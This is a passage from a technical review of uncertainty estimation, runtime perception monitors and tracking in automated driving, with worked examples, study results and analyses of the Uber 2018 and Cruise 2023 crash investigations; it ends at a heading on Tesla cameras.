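Conformal prediction adds a margin with a statistical guarantee to any detector's output. Engineers collect n labelled detections that the detector did not train on and sort their position errors from smallest to largest. The margin q is the error at place (n + 1)(1 − α) in that list, rounded up, where α is the failure rate they accept. With 99 detections and an α of 10%, q is the 90th smallest error. A new detection then lies within q of the true position with a probability of at least 90%, regardless of how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

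The guarantee requires the new detection to be exchangeable with the old ones, which in practice means it comes from the same mix of conditions. Suppose a margin q of 0.6 metres covers 90% of detections in clear weather. If fog triples every error and the errors follow a bell curve, the same margin covers only about 42%. Including some fog in the calibration data doesn't solve this, because the guarantee is an average over all detections. If 5% of detections come from fog, all of those could fall outside the margin without breaking the 90% guarantee.

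Engineers can vary the margin from box to box by multiplying it by the detector's stated standard deviation. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) found that this gave tighter boxes than a single fixed margin while keeping the required coverage. In fog, however, the margin widens only if the stated standard deviation rises. A margin set for the worst case doesn't depend on that, but it is wider than necessary in milder conditions. In general machine-learning tests, *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) found that standard conformal prediction lost its coverage in some test environments, while a worst-case version kept it in all of them but covered far more than necessary.

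A related method, conformal risk control, can limit the share of objects that a detector misses. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) used it to set the confidence threshold above which a camera detector reports a box, with a limit of 20% missed objects. The detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog with one threshold for all weather, and 28 to 36% at night with a threshold calibrated on clear days.

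Calibrating a separate threshold for each condition restored the limit, but at night it produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. The vehicle would also have to identify which condition it was in, and the weather classifiers the team tried could not reliably detect fog.

### Calibration on corrupted input

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence scores are from the truth. Researchers sort the reported boxes into bins by confidence and compute

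ECE = Σ (share of boxes in the bin) × |average confidence − share of boxes that are right|

Suppose a detector outputs 60 boxes with an average confidence of 0.9, of which 80% are right, and 40 boxes with an average confidence of 0.5, of which 40% are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.1, or 10%.

Ovadia and colleagues (2019) showed that calibration gets worse as test data move away from the training data. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested this for 3D detection with the MultiCorrupt faults. They measured expected calibration error (ECE) for the confidence scores and miscalibration area for the position variances. Miscalibration area is the average difference, over all percentages, between how often an interval should contain the true position (say, 68% of the time) and how often it does.

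They also tested two corrections. One adjusts the outputs using labelled clean data. The other also measures how closely each object query's vector resembles those of correctly detected objects in training.

| Detector and correction | ECE, clean → corrupted | Miscalibration area, clean → corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, none | 8.6% → 13.0% | 4.4% → 5.1% |
| Camera, from clean data | 3.0% → 7.4% | 1.7% → 3.8% |
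| Camera, with familiarity | 3.0% → 7.2% | 1.5% → 3.5% |
| Lidar, none | 15.5% → 22.5% | 4.7% → 6.4% |
| Lidar, from clean data | 1.9% → 7.1% | 1.5% → 5.3% |
| Lidar, with familiarity | 1.8% → 6.9% | 1.5% → 4.0% |

Every metric gets worse when the input is corrupted. A correction fitted on clean data still helps, but much less. Accounting for how familiar the input is does little to improve the confidence scores under sensor faults. It helped more when the camera detector was calibrated on data from Boston and tested on data from Singapore, where it cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 5.1% to 3.6%.

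The position variances remain more reliable than the confidence scores. If errors follow a bell curve and every stated standard deviation is too small by the same factor, a miscalibration area of 6.4% means errors are about 1.2 times as large as stated. For the ensemble on clean camera data, the area was 28.9%, which under the same assumptions means errors were almost 3 times as large as stated.

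That result offers limited reassurance because the area, like the box errors in NDS, includes only boxes that match a labelled object, here within 2 metres. A box that fog has pushed 3 metres away isn't counted, however small its stated variance. The area also doesn't distinguish variances that are too small from ones that are too large, so it can't show directly whether the stated variance rose with the corruption.

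The familiarity correction is also limited, since it can at most double a variance. It multiplies each variance by 1 + γ tanh(s × familiarity), where s is fitted to the calibration data and γ can be at most 1 because the factor must stay positive. Any larger increase has to come from the network itself.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether an uncertainty threshold remains valid when conditions change. They ran ensembles of a lidar detector on KITTI and nuScenes and discarded every detection whose uncertainty exceeded the threshold. They chose the threshold in one condition to keep wrong detections below a set share of those accepted, then applied it in another. When they treated frames as independent, some thresholds chosen in clear weather failed in rain, and some chosen for nearby cars failed for distant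 ones. However, the uncertainty ranked wrong detections above correct ones at least as well in rain as in clear weather.

Consecutive frames are not really independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead of frames, neither dataset was large enough to show that any threshold met its target. To show with 95% confidence that the share of wrong detections in a given condition is below 1%, engineers need at least 299 independent recordings in that condition, even if none contains a wrong detection (0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05).

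### What overconfidence does to a track

Suppose a track has the correct position and a variance of 0.25 m², and fog shifts the next detection by 2 metres. If the detector outputs a variance of 0.25 m², as it might on a clear day, the gain is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5 and the track moves 1 metre. If it outputs a variance that reflects the error, 2² = 4 m², the gain is 0.25 / (0.25 + 4) ≈ 0.06 and the track moves only 0.12 metres.

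A gate at three standard deviations accepts the overconfident detection because its Mahalanobis distance is only 2.8. The error also accumulates if the fog shifts several detections in the same direction. The table leaves out process noise.

| | Stated variance 0.25 m² | Stated variance 4 m² |
|---|---|---|
| Track error after one detection | 1.0 m | 0.12 m |
| Track's stated standard deviation | 0.35 m | 0.49 m |
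| Track error after five detections | 1.7 m | 0.48 m |
| Track's stated standard deviation | 0.20 m | 0.44 m |

After five overconfident detections, the track is off by 1.7 metres, but its stated standard deviation is only 20 centimetres. The planner therefore receives a wrong position that looks unusually precise. Even the correct variance doesn't prevent all of the drift, because the filter assumes that errors in successive detections are independent.

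A variance that is too large causes the opposite fault. If the detector outputs a variance of 4 m² for a good detection, and the car ahead has braked and is 3 metres closer than predicted, the track moves only 0.18 metres toward the detection. The track becomes stale even though the sensor is reporting the right position.

### Fitting the noise values to data

*CANMOT* (Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram, 2026) fits R and the process noise Q to nuScenes data separately for each class of object, such as cars, buses and pedestrians. The values are fixed for each class, so they don't change with the weather or the individual detection. The paper compares several ways of choosing them, using two measures. One is tracking accuracy, measured by AMOTA, a version of MOTA averaged over different recall levels. The other is NEES, which should average 9 here because it is calculated over nine quantities.

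| How the noise values were chosen | AMOTA | Mean NEES (ideal: 9) | Errors beyond the stated 95% limit (ideal: 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R measured from detector errors, Q tuned for AMOTA, per class | 73.5 | 20.4 | 24.6% |
| Both tuned for AMOTA, per class | 73.8 | 2,092 | 93.8% |
| Both tuned for AMOTA, same for all classes | 73.3 | 1,903 | 96.1% |

Measuring R greatly improves calibration and lowers AMOTA by 0.3 points. Errors are still typically about 1.5 times as large as stated (a NEES of 20.4), and for buses, 45% of errors exceed the 95% limit. The test is also favourable, because the recordings are not degraded and the team tuned and evaluated the tracker on the same validation recordings.

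Tuning for AMOTA alone makes the stated uncertainty almost meaningless. In the filter's equations, dividing Q, R and the starting covariance by 100 leaves the gain and the estimated positions unchanged at every step, but makes the stated variances 100 times smaller. This tracker's AMOTA would hardly change, because it matches boxes by their geometry and not by Mahalanobis distance. A good AMOTA therefore doesn't show that a planner can rely on the covariance.

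### Telling a parked car from a moving one

A learned variance can be useful without being exact. Schröder and colleagues used one to handle jitter in a detector's bounding boxes. Their research vehicle, which runs Autoware, sometimes assigned parked cars speeds of several metres per second, predicted they would cross its path, and stopped for them.

Their remedy splits an object's last ten detections into an earlier and a later half and computes

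z = |difference between the two average positions| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the average variances that the detector stated in each half. They treat each half as a single observation, because successive detections share errors. If z is below a threshold of about 2, which they tuned by hand, the software sets the object's speed to zero and averages its position. Suppose the two averages are 0.5 metres apart. With a stated standard deviation of 0.1 metres, z is 3.5 and the object counts as moving. With 0.3 metres, z is 1.2 and it counts as parked.

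On nuScenes, this test was no better than Autoware's simple speed threshold, with an average precision of 0.94 against 0.95 for vehicles. On the road, Schröder and colleagues report far fewer unnecessary stops, but they give no count and had no labels showing which objects had moved. They attribute the difference to the many objects in the road data that have a high apparent speed but also a high variance, which are rare in nuScenes. The distributions they plot fit this explanation.

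The variances were less well calibrated on the road data, with a position calibration error of 0.138 compared with 0.056 on nuScenes. About half of the increase seems to come from detecting objects at up to 100 metres instead of about 50. Rough variances were apparently good enough to distinguish wobble from motion, but the team left out the detector's velocity variances because their poor calibration made the results worse.

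In fog, the same test could produce a stale interpretation. At ten detections per second, a car moving at 1 metre per second also shifts by 0.5 metres between the two halves. If the stated standard deviation correctly rises to 1 metre, even a car moving at 5 metres per second falls below the threshold and counts as parked. Its position continues to update, but the planner no longer allows for its movement. Schröder and colleagues saw no such errors in their drives. They suggest that moving cars usually stand clear of other objects and so have small variances, but fog would increase those variances.

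### Objects without a box

A detector attaches its variance and confidence to a box. If it misses a car completely, there is no box and therefore no uncertainty estimate, so the planner receives the same output as for an empty road. Calibration scores don't count these misses. If fog hides seven of ten cars and the detector outputs the other three with suitable confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) can still be zero.

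Such misses can be the main error when conditions change. Oksuz and colleagues (2023), cited by Taylor and colleagues, tested a detector on a different set of driving images from the one it was trained on. It missed 58.1% of the objects, while only 13.2% of the boxes it reported were wrong.

Discarding uncertain boxes leaves even more objects unreported. In Patel and Jung's frame-based tests, the thresholds that still met their target after conditions changed had rejected most of the correct detections. A threshold that accepts almost no boxes meets such a target easily, because a frame with no accepted boxes contains no wrong ones.

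Conformal risk control does count missed objects, but only as an average over labelled data, so it can't be used to identify a particular car that the detector is missing now. Lowering the threshold recovers an object only if the network produced at least a weak candidate box for it. If the network produced no box for more than 20% of the objects, no threshold can keep the share of missed objects within 20%.

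If the detector misses a car that already has a track, the tracker can represent the uncertainty in the track's existence probability. To do this, it needs the detection probability p under current conditions, which a learned variance does not provide. Taylor and colleagues found that 25.1% of objects were missed in fog, which would suggest a p of about 0.75, averaged over near and distant objects. If the car was never detected, it has no track, so neither the detector nor the tracker has an estimate that could become less certain.

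## Monitors that detect degraded sensors and failed perception

A runtime monitor can raise an alarm even when the detector outputs no box, because it can evaluate a whole image or scan. It can check the raw sensor data, the network's internal values, the network's output, or the agreement between sensors. Recent monitors of each kind do better than chance, but those that look for missed objects still raise far too many false alarms to control the brakes on their own.

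### Why most alarms can be false

Three quantities describe how well a monitor works:

- the detection rate is the share of degraded seconds in which it raises an alarm;
- the false-alarm rate is the share of good seconds in which it raises one;
- the time to alert is the delay between the start of a fault and the first alarm.

For rare faults, a low false-alarm rate matters more than a few extra points of detection. Suppose 1% of driving seconds are degraded, and a monitor detects 95% of them but also raises false alarms in 2% of good seconds. In 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, it catches 95 of the 100 degraded seconds and raises 198 false alarms in the 9,900 good ones, so only 32% of its alarms are correct. If just 0.1% of seconds were degraded, that share would fall to about 5%. With 1% degraded, cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would raise the share from 32% to 83%.

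Engineers can filter out brief false alarms by issuing an alert only after three alarms in a row. This would remove nearly all false alarms if they were independent, but they are unlikely to be, since low sun that triggers one will probably still be there a second later. Waiting for three alarms also delays the alert by two seconds, in which a car at 20 metres per second travels 40 metres.

Many studies report AUROC instead of these rates. AUROC is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad frame a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so it is convenient for comparing monitors but a poor guide to how often one would raise a false alarm on the road.

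### Dirt, blur and old data in the raw input

Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, trained networks to label each pixel of a camera image as clear or as one of three grades of dirt. They used the WoodScape dataset's 5,000 public images from soiled car cameras. The best of nine network designs labelled 94.0% of pixels correctly. An older method that labelled small tiles had reached 87.4%, but its developers used a much larger set of images, so the comparison is only rough.

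Beránek and colleagues found 685 WoodScape images with plainly wrong labels and nearly 1,900 more with ambiguous or inconsistent ones. The dataset's original split also put frames from the same sequence into both the training and test sets, which makes a monitor look better than it is. Beránek and colleagues made a new split to fix this, but did not clean the labels in its test set.

Mud over the sky affects pixel accuracy as much as mud over the car ahead. Knowing where the mud is still helps, because a tracker can then lower its detection probability for only the blocked part of the view. Developers have built similar networks for other faults, including one for sun glare mentioned in *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2025).

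Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, covers twelve kinds of degradation with one network, including fog, blur, glare and a blocked lens. It estimates the severity of each from a single image, on a scale from 0 to 1, and combines them into a health score:

health = product over all twelve of (1 − severity)^weight

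The weights reflect how dangerous Aher judges each fault to be. A blocked lens has a weight of 1.84, so a severity of 0.3 lowers the health score to 0.52, which Aher classes as critical. Darkened image corners have a weight of 0.77, so the same severity gives a score of 0.76, which counts only as degraded. Because the health score is a product, one severe fault can bring the score close to zero even if the image is otherwise perfect.

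On simulated faults, the score was off by 0.064 on average. As Aher made the faults worse, the monitor raised its alarm 0.47 severity units before an object detector failed, averaged over the seven faults that made the detector fail. This margin measures severity, not time. Fog that thickens over several minutes would leave plenty of time to react, but a splash of mud can cross the whole margin between two frames.

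Like the variances of a single-frame detector, this health score can't reveal a frozen camera. Software can check for that fault by comparing each image's capture time with the clock, and each image with the one before. Sensor noise changes a live image slightly in every frame, so an exact repeat almost certainly means a freeze. The clock check fails if software puts a new timestamp on old data, as Shahriar and colleagues did in their attack on Autoware. None of these monitoring studies measured how often such checks catch late or frozen input, although the checks take almost no computation.

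### Signs of failure inside the network

A detector can also miss a pedestrian in a good image. Several monitors therefore use the detector's activations, the intermediate values its layers compute. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored the lidar detector CenterPoint on nuScenes without retraining it. They computed the mean, standard deviation, maximum and two percentiles for each channel of selected layers. A small network used these statistics from four labelled frames, spanning 1.5 seconds, to predict whether CenterPoint had missed any road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the vehicle.

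CenterPoint missed at least one object in 15% of the test frames. The first two columns below are measurements, and the third is calculated from them and that 15%.

| Bad frames caught | Good frames with a false alarm | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

An alarm at the 95% setting gives the planner very little information, because 15% of frames are bad anyway. Using four frames instead of one raised AUROC only slightly, from 0.686 to 0.704. The detector's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.436, which is worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because crowded scenes contain both more missed objects and more objects that are easy to detect. They propose TRIM as one lightweight source of evidence among several, which is a fair reading of these numbers.

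Camera monitors have scored higher. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) combined activations from four layers of two camera detectors. Its AUROC was 0.84 and 0.91 on KITTI, and 0.72 and 0.80 on BDD100K, a larger dataset with more varied weather and light. A higher AUROC did not always mean fewer missed failures. With the detector DETR on KITTI, LFA had the best AUROC but missed 21% of the bad frames at its chosen threshold, whereas an older monitor that used only the last layer missed 6%.

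It is also unclear whether engineers need the activations. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) built monitors for LaneSegNet, which maps lanes, and VAD, which plans a path. For each network, they compared a monitor that used activations with one that used only information available outside the network, such as the vehicle's speed and the shapes of the predicted lanes or planned path.

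| Monitored network | AUROC from activations | AUROC from outside information |
|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet | 0.780 | 0.825 |
| VAD | 0.868 | 0.924 |

Adding the activations to the outside information gave no clear improvement for either network. This seems to contradict Keser and Knoll, whose activation monitor beat an output-based one in all four of their comparisons, but their output-based monitor used only confidence scores, while Advani and colleagues gave theirs much more information. Developers of activation monitors should test them against a strong output-based monitor before claiming that access to the network helps.

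The result may not apply to missed objects. Advani and colleagues scored LaneSegNet only on lanes that it had roughly found, and left out frames where no predicted lane matched a real one. Unlike a distorted lane, a car that the detector misses completely may leave no trace in the output, and activations could then be the only evidence inside the network.

### Predicting the detector's own accuracy

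Some monitors estimate a detector's mAP instead of raising a yes-or-no alarm. Yatbaz and colleagues report that Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub trained a network in 2021 to predict this score for each frame from the detector's activations, and later for a sliding window of frames. Training requires labelled recordings so that engineers can compute the true mAP, but the trained network needs no labels on the road.

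Predicted mAP suits gradual faults such as thickening fog, which affect many objects at once, but it is a poor warning of a single dangerous miss. If a detector finds nine of ten cars and makes no false detections, its average precision is about 0.9, even if the missed car is directly ahead. Keser and Knoll therefore count a frame as bad if the detector misses any labelled object, but this means that one missed car far down a side road makes the whole frame bad. TRIM's corridor is a sensible compromise between the two measures.

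A prediction of recall would be more useful to a tracker than either. A monitor that predicted recall separately for near and distant objects would give the tracker the detection probability it needs in fog.

### Objects that vanish or jump

Physics limits how a detector's correct output can change from one frame to the next. A car in plain view for ten seconds can't disappear unless it leaves the sensor's view or something hides it. If its box moves 5 metres between frames a tenth of a second apart, the car would have to be travelling at 50 metres per second relative to the sensor, so the detector has probably made an error.

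*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes a monitor for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, with checks that predict each object's position from its estimated speed and compare it with the next set of detections. Adding these checks raised the best method's precision (the share of reported output faults that were real) from about 90% to 97%. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 93.3% to 93.6% for the most accurate method.

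These checks can't find an object that the detector never reported. They also pass a frozen image as long as the tracked cars keep a steady distance.

### Finding the faulty part

If the camera detector disagrees with both lidar and radar, and those two agree with each other, the camera is the likely culprit. Antonante and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general method. Their diagnostic graph links every test to the faults that could make it fail. One algorithm looks for the smallest set of faults that explains all the failed tests. Another allows for unreliable tests and finds the most probable set, using

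chance that a test passes = product of (1 − d) for each fault present and (1 − a) for each fault absent

where d is the chance that the test catches a given fault and a is the chance that it fails without one. With d at 0.9 and a at 0.01, a test that compares camera and lidar passes with a probability of 0.1 × 0.99, or about 10%, if only the camera is faulty. If both are faulty, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But if both detectors have missed the same car, their outputs agree and the test will nearly always pass. The formula is therefore least accurate in the most dangerous case.

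They tested the method in a driving simulator, with 18 tests that compared the outputs of camera, lidar, radar and the fusion software. The probabilistic algorithm judged 93.3% of possible faults correctly, but this figure overstates its performance because most possible faults are absent at any given moment. Of the faults it reported, 85% were real, and it found 67% of those present. A cruder rule that raised an alarm whenever any test failed was more accurate at detecting that something was wrong, at 89% against 77%. The probabilistic algorithm sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm.

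In one simulated scene, a deer crossed the road and only the radar detected it. The monitor, which did not control the brakes, raised its first alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car could have stopped in 1.4 seconds. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view while the camera and lidar still missed it. The sensor outputs no longer conflicted, so the monitor reported no failure. Antonante and colleagues suggest that the test could account for a deer being unlikely to vanish. This would amount to coasting the radar's track inside the monitor, with the same risk of keeping it after the deer has gone.

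### When all the sensors fail together

The deer scene shows the general weakness of comparing sensors, which is that a comparison cannot detect an object that both sensors miss. Suppose that in clear weather the camera and the lidar each miss a given car in 5% of frames, independently. At least one of them misses it in 9.75% of frames, and they disagree in 9.5%, so a comparison catches 97% of the failures. In fog, suppose each misses the car in 40% of frames and both miss it in 30%, because the same fog bank hides it from both. At least one misses it in 50% of frames, but they disagree in only 20%, so the comparison catches 40% of the failures.

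Radar can help diagnose camera and lidar faults, but only while the radar itself works. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system that does this by treating the radar as fault-free. But radar can also fail, for example through a misaligned antenna, loss of amplifier gain, or reflections that create ghost objects. The paper also points out that a robust fusion network can mask a fault without revealing which sensor has it. The vehicle then drives normally with fewer working sensors than its engineers assume.

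Even in theory, such comparisons are guaranteed to identify only a limited number of simultaneous faults. For the Apollo system, Antonante and colleagues showed that perfect tests would always identify up to five. The guarantee drops to three if a test may pass when everything it compares is faulty. Tests that may pass whenever any fault is present, which they describe as the easiest to build, provide no guarantee.

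### Faults missing from the training data

A monitor trained on labelled faults learns to separate those faults from good data, so it may or may not detect a new kind of fault. For example, Aher's network outputs a severity for each of twelve degradations, but a cracked lens is not among them. A crack might resemble a blocked lens closely enough to lower the health score, or it might leave all twelve severities near zero.

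The gap is wide because the training data is unbalanced. Possenti and colleagues note that most diagnostic models learn from recordings of bad weather, which contain few hardware, calibration or software faults. They have released software that adds 94 kinds of fault to camera, lidar and radar recordings and labels every frame. It can also apply a fault to consecutive frames, so researchers could use it to measure how long a monitor takes to raise an alert. A good test would train a monitor without one whole category, such as calibration faults, and then measure how many faults in that category it catches.

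Novelty detection needs no examples of faults. It models the activations from ordinary driving and raises an alarm when new ones look unusual. Advani and colleagues tested this on LaneSegNet's bird's-eye-view features and got an AUROC of 0.729, compared with 0.773 for a monitor trained on labelled failures. Novelty detection is only slightly worse on known failures, and it might catch unknown ones. It will also raise alarms for harmless novelties such as an oddly painted lorry, so it makes more sense as an addition to a trained monitor than as a replacement.

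Monitors with readable rules are another partial safeguard. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that learns fuzzy rules, which treat conditions as matters of degree rather than yes or no. Engineers can read these rules before the vehicle drives and look for conditions that no rule covers.

### What the vehicle does after an alarm

The right response depends on the fault, and each response has a cost if the alarm is false.

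| What the monitor reports | Response | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| The detector is missing objects | Lower the tracker's detection probability | Tracks of departed cars last longer |
| Boxes are less accurate | Raise the measurement noise R | Tracks respond late to real braking |
| A sensor is frozen or very late | Ignore that sensor | The system loses good data |
| Several sensors are degraded | Slow down, stop or hand over | Needless delay, or a rear-end collision |

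Since many alarms are false, a tracker shouldn't simply switch to its fog settings when it receives one. For example, an alarm might have a 32% chance of being right, with a detection probability of 0.2 in fog and 0.9 in clear air. A car's track starts with an existence probability of 0.95, and the detector then misses the car three times in a row. If the tracker uses a weighted average of the two detection probabilities, 0.68, the existence probability falls to 0.39. If it calculates the fog and clear-air cases separately and then combines them, the existence probability falls only to 0.76, because three misses in a row are also evidence that the fog is real.

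Raising the measurement noise covariance R is the wrong response to a frozen camera, because the repeated detections would still match the track and keep it alive. Ignoring the sensor solves this for an engineered tracker but can disable a learned one. BEVFusion still found many objects with 90% of its lidar points deleted but none with the lidar removed entirely, so switching off a dirty lidar could do more harm than leaving it on. A learned tracker may also have no detection probability or R to adjust. Engineers then have to train it on data with missing sensors, keep a second network ready, or change how the vehicle drives.

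Slowing down works with any kind of tracker. At 20 metres per second, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 43 metres to stop. If dirt has cut its reliable detection range to 25 metres, the car must stay below about 14.6 metres per second, or 52 km/h, to stop within that range. A monitor that estimated the remaining range would be more useful for choosing a safe speed than one that only raised an alarm.

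Not every fault requires a response. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) proposes generating plausible versions of the scene with the fault corrected, then calculating how much riskier the vehicle's plan is in those versions than in the scene the vehicle perceived. The risk would rise a great deal if the vehicle had missed a pedestrian ahead, but hardly at all if it had missed a car on the far side of a divided road. The method requires a monitor to identify the fault first.

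A handover to a human driver is safe only if the monitor raises the alarm while perception is still good enough to drive with, because the driver needs time to take over. Ploter explains that under SAE J3016, the industry standard for driving automation, a Level 3 vehicle (one whose driver must take over on request) has to keep driving for several seconds after requesting a takeover. At 20 metres per second, it covers 100 metres in five seconds while relying on the same perception that triggered the alarm.

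### What the rules require

SAE J3016 is not a law, but two binding rules cover degraded sensors, although regulators may have amended the details since adoption. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping at Level 3. It requires the system to detect and compensate for conditions that shorten its sensors' range, for example by not switching on, slowing down or returning control to the driver. After asking the driver to take over, the system must normally wait at least ten seconds before starting an emergency stop, but it may start one immediately if there is a severe failure.

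The US standard FMVSS 127, published in May 2024, requires automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles from September 2029. The system must continuously check itself for malfunctions, including performance loss caused only by a blocked sensor, and turn on a warning light if it finds one.

As adopted, neither rule sets a minimum detection rate, a maximum false-alarm rate or a time to alert for a degraded sensor. Under Regulation 157, the manufacturer describes its own strategy and the approval authority assesses it. A warning light leaves the response to the driver. Neither rule limits how long a vehicle may keep using tracks from before the fault.

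## What investigations of deployed vehicles show

Crash investigations examine a complete vehicle in real traffic, which most experiments do not. Official documents describe three American cases in enough detail to show where perception went wrong. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, a Cruise robotaxi hit a bus in 2023, and several Teslas crashed in glare, fog or dust. No document reports a faulty sensor in the Uber or Cruise case, so both concern what the software did with good data. In the Tesla crashes, the camera images were poor, and the documents cover missing warnings more than tracks.

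### Tempe, 2018: a discarded history

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The road was dry and had street lighting. The vehicle had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and the driving system reported no sensor failure during the trip.

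Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the earlier positions. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", so it treated them as stationary.

The table follows the NTSB timeline. Radar produced the first row and lidar the other classifications.

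| Seconds before impact | Speed | Class | Predicted path | Vehicle's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and left lane | None |
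| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane | Sounds an alert, plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

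The system tracked the woman for more than five seconds but never classified her as a pedestrian. The Volvo slowed slightly before the emergency for a planned right turn, not in response to her.

The discarded positions were the evidence that she was crossing. A person walking at a typical 1.4 metres per second moves 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second, which detection noise can easily hide. Over the 2.6 seconds between the first lidar detection and the first "bicycle" label, the same person would move 3.6 metres, about the width of a lane.

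But keeping the history might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the class had just stayed the same long enough for the software to use some history. It still predicted travel along the left lane, probably because the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles outweighed a few tenths of a second of movement. The design also didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

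A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have left just enough room to stop. Based on the recorded speeds, the Volvo was then about 48 metres from the point of impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed, so the Volvo needed about 41 metres to stop. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it had only about 22 metres left.

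Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing needless hard braking. After the delay, the system was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Even immediate braking within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because the software predicted the collision too late to leave much distance for braking.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and removed the delay. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. Uber reported that this version classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself. It had also changed other parts of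 the software, so the test doesn't show how much the retained history contributed.

Volvo also simulated its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off while Uber's system was driving. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so these figures are probably optimistic.

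The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, not the tracking fault. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

### San Francisco, 2023: an expectation kept too long

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible connection. According to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, the car hit the bus at about 10 mph and nobody was hurt.

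According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car perceived both sections of an articulated bus as the bus pulled out of a stop ahead of it. The rear section then completely hid the front one, and shortly afterwards the bus slowed down. The software kept predicting that the hidden front section was moving forward and that the rear section would follow it, so the car braked too late, even though the rear section was visibly slowing.

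The expectation was reasonable at first, because the back of a bus follows the front, but it became stale once the visible rear section slowed. A tracker that lets its uncertainty about the hidden front section grow would have been less prone to this error. Suppose the sensors measure the rear section at 2 metres per second, while the software expects the front section to be moving at 6. If both estimates have a variance of 0.25 m²/s², their weighted average is 4 metres per second, twice the real speed. If the variance for the front section has grown to 4 m²/s², the average is 2.2 metres per second. Cruise has not published how its software combined the two estimates, but its account suggests that the prediction for the front section simply took precedence.

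The recall report also leaves open whether the faulty component was learned. Cruise entered "not reported" for the cause, the component's name and its description. A neural network could have learned this expectation from recordings of buses, or an engineer could have written it as a rule about connected sections. The collision shows that deployed software can keep an outdated expectation despite new evidence, but it isn't evidence for or against learned perception.

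Cruise updated the software on all affected vehicles two days later. The recall covered 300 driving systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the recall as a voluntary step taken for transparency after an anomalous event.

As evidence that the problem was rare, Cruise said its cars had driven over a million miles without a human driver and had no other collision of this kind. That figure makes the fault look rarer than it was, because it includes miles driven before the release that introduced the fault on 12 January 2023, only ten weeks before the collision. Cruise also reported that similar collisions were extremely unlikely in simulation, even under very similar conditions, but it gave no figures.

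If the only choice is how much of the past to keep, Uber's software needed to keep more and Cruise's needed to keep less. A better rule would keep an object's old positions as evidence of its motion but give predictions about its hidden parts less weight the longer they stay hidden.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

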